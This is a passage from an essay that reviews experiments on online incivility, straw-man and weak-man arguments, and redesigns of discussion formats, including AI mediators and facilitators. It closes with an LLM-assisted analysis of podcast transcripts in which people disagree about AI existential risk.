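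What commenters argue seems to matter more than how rudely they argue it. Chen and Xia (2024), in *Are online users influenced by what other users say*, pooled 44 studies that compared comments agreeing with a message to comments opposing it. Readers' beliefs and attitudes moved towards the comments, with a correlation of 0.29, or about 0.6 standard deviations. The effect on behaviour was much smaller (0.09). The two meta-analyses measured different outcomes, so the comparison between argument and rudeness is loose. Readers are not necessarily wrong to be swayed, since a comment may point out a problem that the article missed.

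The proportion of hostile comments matters too. News Co/Lab's *Conflict in the comment section can hurt a news site’s credibility* (2019) describes two experiments by University of Texas researchers with 1,576 people in total. Readers tolerated some rudeness, but thought less of the site when at least 75% of the comments were uncivil. Their view of the site was almost the same whether the civil or the uncivil comments came first. Most real threads are far less hostile than that, and even in the Reddit communities that exist to fight about AI, about 30% of opening posts are toxic. But these experiments measured opinions of a news site, and readers may be more or less forgiving about other things.

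Another limit of the experiments on nanotechnology and refugees is that people read one short set of comments, once, and answered questions straight afterwards. A regular reader of a hostile forum sees thousands of such comments over several years. The small effects might add up, or the reader might stop noticing the insults, and these experiments can't show which. None of the experiments asked about AI, and a rating of risks against benefits is very different from a probability of existential catastrophe, so we can't convert a quarter of a point on the nanosilver scale into a change in Tom's 0.1%.

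### Insults aimed at scientists

Arguments about AI risk easily become arguments about whom to believe, so the effect of insults on an expert's standing may matter more than their effect on views of the technology. A preregistered experiment with 1,246 German internet users tested the effect on standing. Participants saw two social media posts in which invented scientists linked to interviews about their work. For half the participants, two abusive comments followed each post. One asked which fake university the scientist had graduated from, and another mocked the scientist's looks.

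Among people who saw the abuse, trust in the attacked scientists averaged 3.39 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.65 among people who saw no comments, a difference of 0.32 standard deviations. The drop was larger among men than women, and among people who already saw academics as a self-serving elite. Trust in scientists in general did not change (3.71 with the abuse, 3.69 without).

The participants also rated a claim by one of the scientists, that rising carbon dioxide levels threaten human nutrition. Those who had seen the abuse accepted the claim about as readily as those who had not. The researchers caution that the claim appeared later in the questionnaire, well away from the insults. Readers who see a warning and abuse of its author on the same screen might react differently.

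The study compared abusive comments with no comments at all, so it can't separate the effect of rudeness from the effect of any criticism. The researchers also removed 1,645 people who failed an attention check, more than they kept. That makes sense for measuring what abuse does to people who notice it, but many real readers are only half paying attention, and the study leaves open how abuse affects them.

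If the result carries over to AI, a scientist who warns of catastrophe and gets many abusive comments would lose some personal credibility, but the public's view of scientists in general would stay much the same.

### Conflict without insults

Anderson's team varied rudeness and held disagreement constant. In a study described in NC State University's *Nuance or Conflict*, Binder, Hillback and Brossard instead varied how a news story presented scientists' disagreement. They divided 250 college students into four groups. One read a story about nanotechnology that quoted scientists in plain conflict. Another read a story in which the scientists still disagreed but kept their caveats, such as a remark that data were lacking. A third read a story without quotations, and the fourth read nothing.

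For most students, the story made no significant difference to how risky nanotechnology seemed. But among students who were highly deferential to scientific authority, those who read the conflict story saw significantly more risk than those who read the nuanced one. Those who read a story without quotations, or no story, were about halfway between. The conflict story did not make people more certain of their views.

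This is another interaction, and it rests on a small group, since only some of the roughly 60 students in each condition were highly deferential. Taken at face value, it shows that polite coverage can shift perceived risk by leaving out the scientists' own doubts. The students affected were those who trusted scientists most, and worrying more is a fair response when the experts you rely on seem to disagree. Any mistake they made came from what the reporter cut. Short posts about AI risk leave out the same kind of material, though this experiment did not test them.

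People can polarise without any visible conflict. In an experiment by the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how values shape views of risk, 1,850 people were given balanced information about nanotechnology and split according to their existing attitudes to technological risk. So when a thread about AI leaves readers further apart, its rudeness may have contributed little.

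Insults do reliably make people feel worse. Rosenberg (2025), in *Incivility makes me angrier than uncivil disagreement*, found that incivility raised readers' anger and anxiety with or without disagreement. But what counts as an insult depends partly on the reader. *Incivility Does Not Exist* (2025) argues that incivility is a matter of perception, not a fixed property of the text. Even in the German experiment, where the abuse was blatant, 11% of people who saw no comments reported seeing harassment. Most experiments use insults nearly everyone would recognise, but real threads contain a lot of sarcasm and bluntness that some readers find rude and others funny.

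### What loud posts suggest about the other side

Hostile comments can also mislead readers about what other people think, even if the readers' own views of the technology don't change. Lück and Nardi describe an experiment by Hwang, Kim and Huh (2014), who showed people civil or uncivil comments on a YouTube video about health care. The uncivil comments did not directly polarise readers' own attitudes, but they made readers think the public was more polarised.

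Part of the error may come from reading anger into posts. Brady and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when they wrote a post and asked other people to judge the writer's outrage from the post. The observers saw more outrage than the writers reported. According to the summary in *Joining the gender war online*, this misreading inflated people's sense of hostility between groups. However, writers may play down their anger when a researcher asks about it, which would exaggerate the gap.

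The selection of posts people see adds to the problem. According to *Morality in the anthropocene*, immoral acts that people learn about online tend to provoke more outrage than those they witness in person, probably because the online ones are more extreme. Quarrels in threads also stay visible, which is how Bor and Petersen explained why politics seems nastier online than face to face.

A few frequent posters can make a group look angrier than it is. Suppose 100 people on a forum worry about AI. Five are furious and post ten times a day, while the other 95 are calm and post once a week. In a week, the five write 350 posts and the others write 95. Nearly four in five posts are then furious, and someone who reads them all may conclude that most worried people are furious too, even though every post is genuine. Real forums are probably less lopsided, since on Twitter most toxic posts came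 from a large number of people who were each toxic occasionally.

*Moral grandstanding in public discourse* reports that perceived political polarisation seems to outpace actual polarisation, which suggests that people overestimate the distance between camps. The researchers discussed here did not measure whether people who worry about AI and people who don't also overestimate their differences. The anti-AI and pro-AI communities on Reddit would be an obvious place to look, since many of their insults are aimed at people on the other side.

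Contact with opponents can also correct such mistakes. In Lück and Nardi's experiment, readers said they understood the other side better after comments that opposed their view than after comments that agreed with it (2.65 versus 2.13 on a five-point scale). Among readers of opposing comments, those who saw civil ones reported more understanding than those who saw rude ones (2.82 versus 2.48), although the researchers advise caution about this comparison. Overall, readers of rude comments were also less willing than readers of civil ones to discuss the issue with opponents (3.13 versus 3.40).

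## Misrepresenting the other side: experiments on straw men

Readers also get wrong ideas about a position when its opponents describe it inaccurately. Critics can do this politely, so counting insults would not detect it. Philosophers have mostly studied the problem by analysing examples, and experiments on it are recent.

### How a straw man works

The British Labour Party's 2015 election manifesto said that immigration had made an important contribution to the country but "needs to be properly controlled". Two years later the Conservative prime minister, Theresa May, told voters that Labour "want uncontrolled migration". *Message Distortion as a Campaign Strategy* (Somer-Topcu and Tavits, 2023) uses these two statements as an example of how one party distorts another's message.

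A straw man like this one takes four steps. Someone makes a claim, here that immigration is good but needs controls. An opponent restates it in a form that is easier to attack, that Labour wants no controls. The opponent attacks the restated version, which is easy because few voters want no controls at all. The audience then credits the opponent with refuting the original claim, which happens only if it doesn't compare the two versions. Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, point out that people can detect a misrepresentation only if they know the correct representation.

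A small change of wording can misrepresent a claim, such as replacing "some" with "everyone". Suppose Nadia writes that advanced AI might end in catastrophe and puts the chance at 25%. Tom, who puts it at 0.1%, replies that chatbots are not about to kill us all, and lists things that chatbots can't do. Everything on his list may be true, but Nadia wrote "might" and meant future systems. She could misrepresent him too, by treating his 0.1% as a belief that nothing can go wrong and then listing past accidents, when he does expect accidents but not ones that end civilisation.

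A paraphrase can be unwelcome without being a straw man. May could have predicted that Labour's refusal to promise immigration targets would leave migration uncontrolled in practice, and Labour could have answered that prediction. She went further and presented uncontrolled migration as something Labour wanted.

### The weak man

Ribeiro (2008), in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?*, summarises a distinction that Talisse and Aikin (2006) drew in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*. In the representation form, the familiar straw man, a critic misrepresents the strength of an opponent's argument. In the selection form, which Talisse calls the weak man, the critic need not misquote anybody, but misrepresents the strength of the opposition as a whole by picking a weak opponent to criticise. Ribeiro asks whether philosophy professors sometimes do this in their ordinary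 teaching.

A suspicious reader can catch Tom misquoting Nadia by scrolling up to her post. But if he accurately quotes a foolish post by some other worried person, the reader has to know that better arguments exist to see the problem. A commenter on The Non Sequitur's blog post *The weak man* adds that the tactic also discourages people from finding out whether they do. Once the opposition's "best" argument has apparently been refuted, there seems to be no reason to wait for a reply.

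Large public threads make weak men easy to find. Suppose that one post in a thousand on one side of an argument is foolish, and that posts are independent. The chance of finding at least one foolish post among n posts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. In a seminar where that side makes 20 contributions, the chance is about 2%. In 5,000 posts it is over 99%, and a critic can expect to find about five. The study of AI communities on Reddit scored 14,433 posts from the pro-AI side alone, so at this rate opponents would have about 14 to choose from. At half the rate, they would still have about seven. Bloggers have called picking out such posts to represent a side "nut picking" since 2006.

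But attacking a weak argument is often fair. The Non Sequitur post observes that real people make a lot of bad arguments, and that refuting one is a fault only if the critic claims to have refuted something stronger. Some bad arguments are also popular. The forum post *What are the limits of the weak man* quotes a scale from the economist Bryan Caplan, which grades criticism of a group by whether no adherents, some, many or most of them hold the foolish position.

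A critic who quotes someone nearly certain of an AI disaster as typical of worried researchers is attacking a weak man, even if the quotation is accurate. In the survey of AI researchers that Kauk compared with language models, no more than about one in twenty put the chance of disaster above 70%. Estimates of roughly zero were less unusual, given by at least one in twenty. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at zero may still expect AI to cause fraud, accidents or unemployment, so it is a straw man to report that they believe nothing can go wrong.

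### Can people state the other side's view?

Some straw men are probably honest mistakes. In *The straw man effect*, Yeomans (2022) tested how well people know their opponents' case with an imitation game. Supporters and opponents of ObamaCare, the 2010 US health insurance law, described the most common arguments for and against it. They had an incentive to do this well, which removed much of the temptation to caricature. Yeomans used language-processing software to look for biases and gaps in what they wrote.

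The partisans were not very good at imitating their opponents, and they also had trouble telling genuine arguments from imitations. The imitations were generally less extreme than the genuine arguments, which is surprising if you think of a straw man as an exaggeration. Perhaps people who don't find an argument compelling write a bland version of it, which is also easy to refute. More politically sophisticated people described their own side better, but not the other side.

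If the same is true of AI, years of reading about why it might be dangerous would not teach someone why a sceptic is unconvinced. But the failure isn't inevitable. In one adversarial collaboration, worried and unworried forecasters could summarise each other's views well, though they still disagreed. Yeomans's partisans were also describing the arguments of a large and varied public, which is harder than describing the views of people you have talked to.

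### Do audiences notice?

Schumann (2022), in *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?*, showed 40 short dialogues to 75 French speakers, split between two experiments. In one dialogue, Barbara argues that young parents should get more support because having a child is expensive. In the fair version, Alexandre replies that the family allowance should go up since parents are under economic pressure. In the distorted version, he replies that it should go up "since it is only about the money".

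Participants rated how much Alexandre seemed to agree with Barbara's reason, on a scale from 1 to 6. The average rating was 4.65 for fair replies and 4.04 for distorted ones. The gap was smaller when the question was about her proposal (4.65 versus 4.42). It made no difference whether Schumann asked about agreement or disagreement.

Schumann's conclusion that people are not easily fooled is broader than the results support. An average of 4.04 is on the "agree" side of the midpoint, so readers tended to think that a man mocking Barbara's reason more or less shared it, possibly because they missed the sarcasm. A reader can also notice that two people disagree without noticing that one has misrepresented the other.

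Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024), in *Fallacies and biases*, studied how distorting an opponent's position and readers' own politics affect judgments of arguments. Their 20 participants were left-leaning and strongly interested in politics, with an average age of 25. They read 30 exchanges on subjects such as refugees and abortion. In 20 of these, the second speaker distorted what the first had said. For example, one speaker called for more help for refugees fleeing war, and the other replied that the country can't let in "anyone and everyone" without background checks. Participants were told to ignore their own views and rate the quality of each argument from 1 to 10.

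| Politics of the reply | Average rating, fair reply | Average rating, straw man |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 7.09 | 6.01 |
| Right-wing | 3.12 | 2.50 |

Readers' politics affected ratings much more than straw men did. Left-wing replies scored 3.66 points higher than right-wing ones on average, while a straw man lowered the rating by 0.85 points. A left-wing reply that misrepresented its target scored almost twice as high as a right-wing reply that didn't. Still, readers gave lower ratings to misrepresentations from both sides, and the drop was, if anything, larger for their own side.

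When participants explained their ratings in interviews afterwards, they mentioned the distortion less than half the time. Seremeta and colleagues had expected people to spot an opponent's straw man more readily than an ally's, but found no clear difference. Some participants may have noticed distortions without mentioning them.

The study had 20 participants, all from the left, so it provides little evidence about readers in general. The fair and distorted replies also dealt with different subjects, so the fair ones may have been better arguments. But the effect of politics is too large for these flaws to explain, and it is the more worrying result for threads where most readers have already picked a side.

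### Does it pay?

A debater who distorts an opponent's position might gain by it even if careful readers disapprove. In *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, Younis (2026) tested this in three experiments, registering the predictions in advance. In each, 200 participants read six exchanges about which of two charities should receive a donation.

Speaker A always gave two reasons for one charity. Depending on the version, Speaker B then restated those reasons accurately, misrepresented them or ignored them. In all three versions, Speaker B went on to give the same argument for the other charity. In a pretest, 81 other people rated the accurate restatements 4.88 out of 7 for accuracy and the distorted ones 2.54, so the distortions were noticeable.

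Each experiment measured a different outcome on seven-point scales. The table shows how Speaker B's ratings after misrepresenting Speaker A differed from B's ratings in the other two versions.

| Outcome | Compared with restating accurately | Compared with ignoring A's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | −0.39 | −0.35 |
| Reasonableness | −0.74 | −0.67 |
| Agreement and persuasion | −0.15 (no clear difference) | +0.03 (no clear difference) |

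Distortion made Speaker B seem less trustworthy, by about a third of a standard deviation, and less reasonable, by about half of one. Younis had predicted that it would also make B less persuasive, but it didn't clearly change how persuasive readers found B or which charity they said they would choose. Given the precision of the measurements, an effect on persuasion of much more than a third of a point in either direction is unlikely. Younis's explanation is that B's own argument never changed, so readers could judge it on its merits and mark B down separately for unfairness.

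However, readers rated Speaker B about the same when B restated A's reasons accurately as when B ignored them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, drawing on the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, recommends restating an opponent's view faithfully, partly because the opponent will then be more willing to listen. Younis's experiments did not test that benefit, because the participants were onlookers. Speaker B also never answered the reasons he restated, whereas earlier research found that messages gain credibility when they raise opposing arguments and refute them.

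Less attentive readers may react differently. Younis describes a 2009 experiment by Bizer and colleagues in which people chose between two invented political candidates, one of whom sometimes used a straw man. The straw man made no difference overall, but it helped the candidate when the election was in a distant state and readers had little at stake. Someone scrolling past a quarrel about AI is probably more like those readers than like a participant who has to rate every speaker. The loss of trust may also matter little in a thread, since most readers will never come across the same poster again.

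### Voters who partly believed the distortion

Evidence from elections looks worse for the victims of straw men. Somer-Topcu and Tavits used newspaper coverage of 17 elections in nine European countries to compare how the two largest parties described themselves with how they described each other. When a rival's description matched a party's own, voters tended to place the party where it placed itself. This link between voters' views and the party's own weakened as the two descriptions moved apart, and disappeared once they were 0.3 apart on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). This is only a correlation, and a party that describes itself misleadingly could lead rivals to contradict it and voters to doubt it.

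The researchers then ran an experiment in Britain in the autumn of 2019, with 9,562 people. Some read a moderate statement by Labour or the Conservatives about their own policy on immigration or the environment. Others read the same statement followed by a rival's more extreme account of that policy. Everyone then placed the party on a ten-point scale. The rival's account shifted the average placement about 0.6 points towards the extreme in three of the four comparisons, and 1.4 points in the fourth, on the Conservatives and the environment. Even the party's own supporters placed it further towards the extreme, though the shift was usually a little smaller than among the rival's supporters.

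It is less clear that the rival's account misled readers. A third group, who read no statement, placed the Conservatives 1.6 points closer to the anti-environment end than people who had read only the party's own words. For the Conservatives, the rival's account mostly returned readers to the view the public already held, possibly because of the party's record. On immigration, the "distortion" was a speech by the Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn attacking the government's "hostile environment" policies, which were real. The Labour results are better evidence that distortion works. People who had read nothing placed Labour about where its own statement put it, and the Conservative account moved readers away from that position.

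### What a reader can check

Straw men seem to fail in arguments about charity but work in elections. This is probably partly because Younis's readers could check the original claim, which was right above the distortion, while a newspaper reader may see only the rival's account. But the British participants also had the party's own statement in front of them and still partly believed the rival.

They could not check whether the statement was complete. Speaker A's whole position was two reasons on a screen, but a party's position also includes its record and its plans, and politicians have good reasons to sound moderate before an election. So it is not foolish for a reader who gets two conflicting accounts to settle somewhere in between.

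The two studies also measured different outcomes. Younis examined what readers thought of the issue and of the person who distorted an opponent's view, while Somer-Topcu and Tavits examined what readers thought the target believed. A single distortion could somewhat reduce readers' trust in its author and leave their views on the issue unchanged, yet still give them a wrong idea of the other side.

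A reply that distorts Nadia's AI post and appears directly under it resembles the charity exchange, because readers can compare the two in seconds. A post on another site about what "doomers" believe is more like an election campaign, because no single text establishes what a whole camp thinks. If so, Nadia has less reason to worry about replies than about what people write about her camp elsewhere. Younis chose charity partly to avoid overtly political content, and cautions that the results may not hold for more polarising topics, and AI may well be one.

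Even the target of a straw man may fall for it. Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, argues that people are vulnerable if they have never fully worked out their reasons or have forgotten some of them. This might help explain why party supporters accepted part of a rival's description of their own party. Many people with a view about AI risk have never written down their reasons for it. If Tom remembers only that he once read a convincing rebuttal, he may end up defending the claim that nothing can go wrong with AI, because his opponents keep telling him he believes it.

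## Experiments that change how an online discussion is run

If the format of a thread makes people hostile or misinformed, changing the format should change the result. Researchers have tested this on a live news site, in people's own social media feeds, and in small groups that exchanged opinions through software. They measured different outcomes, and very few checked whether people reached a correct answer.

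| What changed | Who took part | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Replies nested under the comment they answer | Users of a Spanish news site (5.4 million comments) | Back-and-forth replies |
| Warnings about rising tension | Volunteers on r/ChangeMyView (47 in a survey, 14 in a randomised trial) | Tone |
| Fewer or more hostile posts in a feed | 1,256 American partisans on X | Feeling towards opponents |
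| Group statements drafted by AI | 5,734 UK residents | Agreement |
| AI facilitator for a group choosing a candidate | 138 groups | Accuracy |

### Nested replies

Some sites show comments as a flat list sorted by time, while others show them as a tree, with each reply under the comment it answers. The Spanish news site Menéame switched from a list to a tree in January 2015. *To Thread or Not to Thread* (Aragón, Gómez and Kaltenbrunner, 2017) compared discussions of 72,005 front-page stories from before and after the switch.

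The researchers measured reciprocity, which reflects how many of the reply links between users in a discussion ran in both directions. Reciprocity had been rising for years, so a plain before-and-after comparison would have exaggerated the effect of the redesign. They instead fitted one line to the monthly figures before the redesign and another to the figures after it. Reciprocity jumped by about 0.02 at the redesign, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and then rose faster than before. By the end of 2015 it was roughly 0.06 above the level projected from the old trend.

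Menéame switched everyone at once, so there was no control group, and another event that month could have contributed. It is also unclear whether more reciprocity is good, because two people who keep answering each other may be explaining themselves or trading insults, and the researchers did not analyse what the comments said. On Twitter, conversations with more back-and-forth were less toxic than pile-ons of similar size, which is mildly encouraging.

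The tree also had drawbacks. Popular comments drew even more replies than before, and early comments and their branches stayed at the top of the page. Aragón and colleagues note that new contributions unconnected to earlier arguments become harder to see. A group that needs all its members' evidence could therefore miss something that a latecomer knows and nobody else has mentioned.

Budak, Garrett and colleagues (2017) also studied threading in *Threading is Sticky* and found that it kept people coming back to news forums. They attributed this mainly to threading making it easier to reply, and less to users paying more attention to norms of reciprocity or civility.

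### A warning before posting

Software can forecast whether a conversation will derail, though with many false alarms. In *Thread With Caution*, Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022) showed such forecasts to people while they were writing. Their browser extension, ConvoWizard, ran on r/ChangeMyView with the moderators' agreement. When a user clicked "reply", it displayed a red warning if the conversation already looked tense. It then rescored the draft every five seconds and showed whether posting it would probably raise or lower the tension. It did not advise users whether to post.

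Forty-seven people used the tool for a month and completed a survey. Fourteen then finished a two-month trial in which the software randomly showed or hid its warnings in each discussion. The researchers compared 334 replies written with warnings switched on to 334 written with them switched off, matched by author and by how tense the conversation was.

In tense conversations, writers with the tool spent 189.5 seconds on a reply, compared with 174.2 seconds without it. They also wrote a larger share of their sentences as questions (20.4% versus 15.3%) and of their comments in a formal style (87.1% versus 81.8%). The estimated tension of a draft tended to rise as people wrote without warnings and fall as they wrote with them, but both trends were very weak. Many of the replies came from the same few people, so even the statistically significant differences are tentative.

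Users were more enthusiastic than one would expect from these numbers. In the survey, 77% found the warnings at least somewhat useful, and 54% said the tool had stopped them from posting something they would have regretted. However, 62% said false alarms were a common problem. People who volunteer for a study of civility probably care more about it than the average commenter does.

The same model produced the warnings and scored the drafts, so a falling score might mean only that people had learned which words triggered the warnings. One participant "kept rewording my reply until it stopped showing up orange." Another avoided the word "you", one of the weak warning signs researchers found in Wikipedia disputes, without changing the substance of the message. The study did not establish whether the other person replied more politely or whether fewer conversations derailed.

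Chang and colleagues worry that such tools could discourage disagreement, or police the tone of people whom others already tend to silence. The tools could also make criticism less clear. If someone drafts "your safety test does not show what you think it shows" and softens it until the tool's colour changes, the reply will be more polite, but its reader may no longer realise that the test is flawed.

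### Fewer hostile posts in the feed

Warnings can only affect people who write. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment that changed what people read on X during the 2024 US election campaign. *Science* published it in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

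Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between parties, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. Feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days. In one experiment, the extension then pushed the flagged posts far down the feed for a week, and in another it inserted extra ones. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds stayed unchanged throughout.

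Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with the control groups, those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. The uncertainty ranges are wide, 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first result and 0.17 to 4.79 for the second. People also felt less angry and sad while scrolling through the calmer feed, by about 4 to 5 points out of 100, but these effects did not show up in the survey afterwards.

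The shift in warmth was two degrees out of 100, which is a small change in any one person. The researchers equate it to about three years' change in how Americans feel about the other party, which sounds large partly because national averages move slowly, by about 0.7 degrees a year on these figures.

Still, this is good evidence that what people see in a feed affects how they feel about opponents. The researchers randomised the treatment, used people's real feeds, and found that 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. It is less clear how long the effect lasts, because the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended. The experiment changed which posts people saw but not the rules for replying, so it is better evidence about ranking than about the thread as a format.

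### An AI that drafts the group's statement

A more radical change is to stop people from replying to one another. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

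Participants, usually five to a group, each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the software uses these predictions to run a simulated election. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves and privately criticise the winner. The system writes new versions in response, and the members rank those. They then choose between the best original and the best revision. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

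The researchers compared the machine with human mediators by having one person in each of 75 groups write a statement, with training and a promised bonus if the group preferred it. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and neither kind of statement went through a round of criticism in this comparison.

People can prefer a statement without changing their minds, so the team also asked participants for their own positions before and after. They scored each group by the gap between the share who agreed with a proposition and the share who disagreed. A group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20 points, and one that splits 4–1 scores 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one person changing sides in one of every five groups. In one sample, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

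In another 75 groups, members rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change. The mediated groups did come somewhat closer in their views, so reading what others thought does not by itself explain the result. Views converged to a similar degree in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that much of the effect comes from the mediation procedure and that the AI may not be essential.

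Wording also mattered. Participants reported no change in their view in about 60% of rounds, yet in two-thirds of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had originally written. A well-written statement can win support from people who still disagree. For example, Nadia and Tom could both endorse "AI could do serious harm, and governments should study the risk", and a reader could not tell from it how far apart their views are.

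The team repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Agreement rose again, and groups tended to move in the same direction on several issues. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no evidence that a slant in the AI's statements caused these shifts. But they left out the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally hears, and the AI does not check facts, so if participants' opinions are ill-informed, the group statement may be too. The results therefore show that participants converged on policy, but not whether their new position was better than the old one.

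### Does mediation smooth over minority views?

In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) warns that automated summaries tend to lose uncommon views and make people sound more united than they are. Weinberg imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of which raise concerns about one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might fold those 200 into a vague category such as "community impact", or omit them.

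Some critics object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, because Habermas did not argue that discussion should be steered towards consensus.

DeepMind's researchers have evidence on the first objection. They used software to place opinions and group statements on a line between the two sides of each question, and estimated how much weight the statements gave to each side. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave them a weight of 0.29. After the round of criticism, the weight rose to 0.36, more than their share of the group. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) adds that designers could deliberately choose a voting rule that amplifies minorities.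 The 2024 paper responds to the objection about the goal of agreement by arguing that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a settled disagreement.

The reply is partly convincing for small groups. A statement can lean towards the minority without including the minority's particular reason. Outside readers found no clear difference between the AI's statements and the human mediators' in whether they included the minority view. Opinions also still moved towards the majority more often than away from it, with the majority growing in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

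The groups had at most five members, so a lone dissenter made up at least a fifth of the group. Weinberg's 200 commenters make up only a fiftieth of theirs, and the experiments did not test anything on that scale. Losing a rare view could do serious harm in an argument about AI, because the lone dissenter may be the person who has seen a worrying test result.

*Habermolt* (2026), a follow-up, proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because an AI mediator saves the mediator's time but not the participants', who must still read, write and come back. This could include many more people, but those who leave the arguing to a representative may learn little about why others disagree.

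### Better manners and better judgement

A discussion can become friendlier without its participants getting better at telling what is true. Anderson, Byles and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing affective polarization does not affect false news sharing or truth discernment*, experimentally improved people's feelings about supporters of the opposing party. This had no measurable effect on their intentions to share true or false news, or on the gap between the two. Sharing intentions are only a rough guide to belief, but the result is a reason not to treat the two extra degrees of warmth on X as a gain in judgement.

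Researchers measure tone and feeling much more often than accuracy, probably because software can score politeness on any topic, while scoring accuracy requires a question with a known answer. Even a study of discussion quality may not measure accuracy. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected on a policy with an AI before discussing it in a group, and the main outcome was an automated score of how well the group deliberated.

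*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) asked groups to choose the best candidate when the researchers knew which one that was. Some facts about the candidates were available to the whole group, and others only to some members. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose correctly. With an AI facilitator, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), and the result was the same with a second version of the facilitator. If a third of groups typically choose correctly without a facilitator, the margin of error allows a true success rate of about 36% to 75% with one. The study had no groups with a human facilitator, and a competent one might have helped just as much.

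Asking participants how they felt could miss a gain like this. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups divided money among charities with or without an AI facilitator. Average satisfaction was 4.5 in every condition, and participants felt about as well heard without the facilitator (4.5) as with it (4.4). The tasks differ, so this result can't be compared directly with the previous one, but an organiser who had only the satisfaction scores might conclude that facilitators don't help.

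*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) measured both how well heard people felt and objective results. An AI facilitator that had learned its own instructions did about as well as an expert one on both, while using 29% fewer words. However, the participants for each facilitator came from separate studies, so differences between the people could have hidden a difference between the facilitators.

The candidate task also suits a facilitator unusually well, because the group already had the facts it needed but had trouble getting people to share and use them. Some disputes about AI risk are like this. Nadia and Tom, however, drew different conclusions from the same report. A facilitator could make their disagreement explicit, but pooling facts would not settle it.

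## What the public argument about AI risk turns on: evidence from transcripts

If most public disputes about AI are like Nadia and Tom's, politer threads and fairer paraphrases would help people understand one another, but much of the disagreement would remain. Finding out whether most disputes are like theirs requires analyzing real arguments to see where the two sides start to disagree.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, in which Fridman interviews researchers, executives and writers, often for two or three hours. The episodes date from April 2018 to March 2026.

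### Taking an argument apart

The researchers treat an opinion as a conclusion that rests on a chain of premises. Each premise belongs to one of five types.

| Type | What the premise states | Example from a guest's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | What is or was the case | Social media does not provide true connection |
| Forecast | What will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually |
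| Causal | What leads to what | A personal AI assistant will block other AIs' attempts at persuasion |
| Definitional | What a word covers | True connection requires being deeply seen and understood |
| Evaluative | What is good or bad | Replacing human company with AI in dating is undesirable |

The type of dispute matters because it suggests what might end it. People can check forecasts by waiting to see what happens, and they can test causal claims through research. If they are using a word differently, they need to notice that. If their values conflict, they may only be able to bargain.

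Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarised what a guest had said about AI and then extracted the conclusions and premises. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared their versions at each stage and produced a final one. The models also added premises that a speaker had left out, on the assumption that the speaker intended a coherent argument. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared keeping a superintelligence safe to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century. The models added the unstated premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

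The method yielded 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, and 76.0% of them rested on at least one unstated premise. Guests left 43% of their value judgments and 40% of their definitions unstated, compared with 9% of their factual claims and 5% of their forecasts. Readers who disagree with an unstated premise have to guess what it is, and if they guess uncharitably, they end up arguing against a straw man.

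Two doctoral students checked the models' work by extracting the arguments from 30 summaries themselves and then judging the models' versions. In November 2025, one or both were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains, and they had found arguments that the models missed. In June 2026, they looked at new output for the same 30 summaries and accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation. These results are reassuring about the extraction, but the students worked from summaries that the models had written, so they could not have caught anything the summaries left out or distorted.

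### Where optimists and pessimists part

The podcast yielded 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one gives 9,222 pairs, or 9,182 after dropping those in which both came from the same person. The models classified each pair by whether one person could hold both conclusions, and labelled 7,526 pairs (82.0%) as incompatible.

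On the same test, only 36.9% of the opposed pairs about jobs contradicted each other, and only 25.7% of those about AI and human relationships. For example, a person can believe both that AI companions comfort isolated old people and that they will draw some young people away from human partners. Optimists and pessimists on these subjects often make claims that can both be true, while on existential risk they mostly do disagree.

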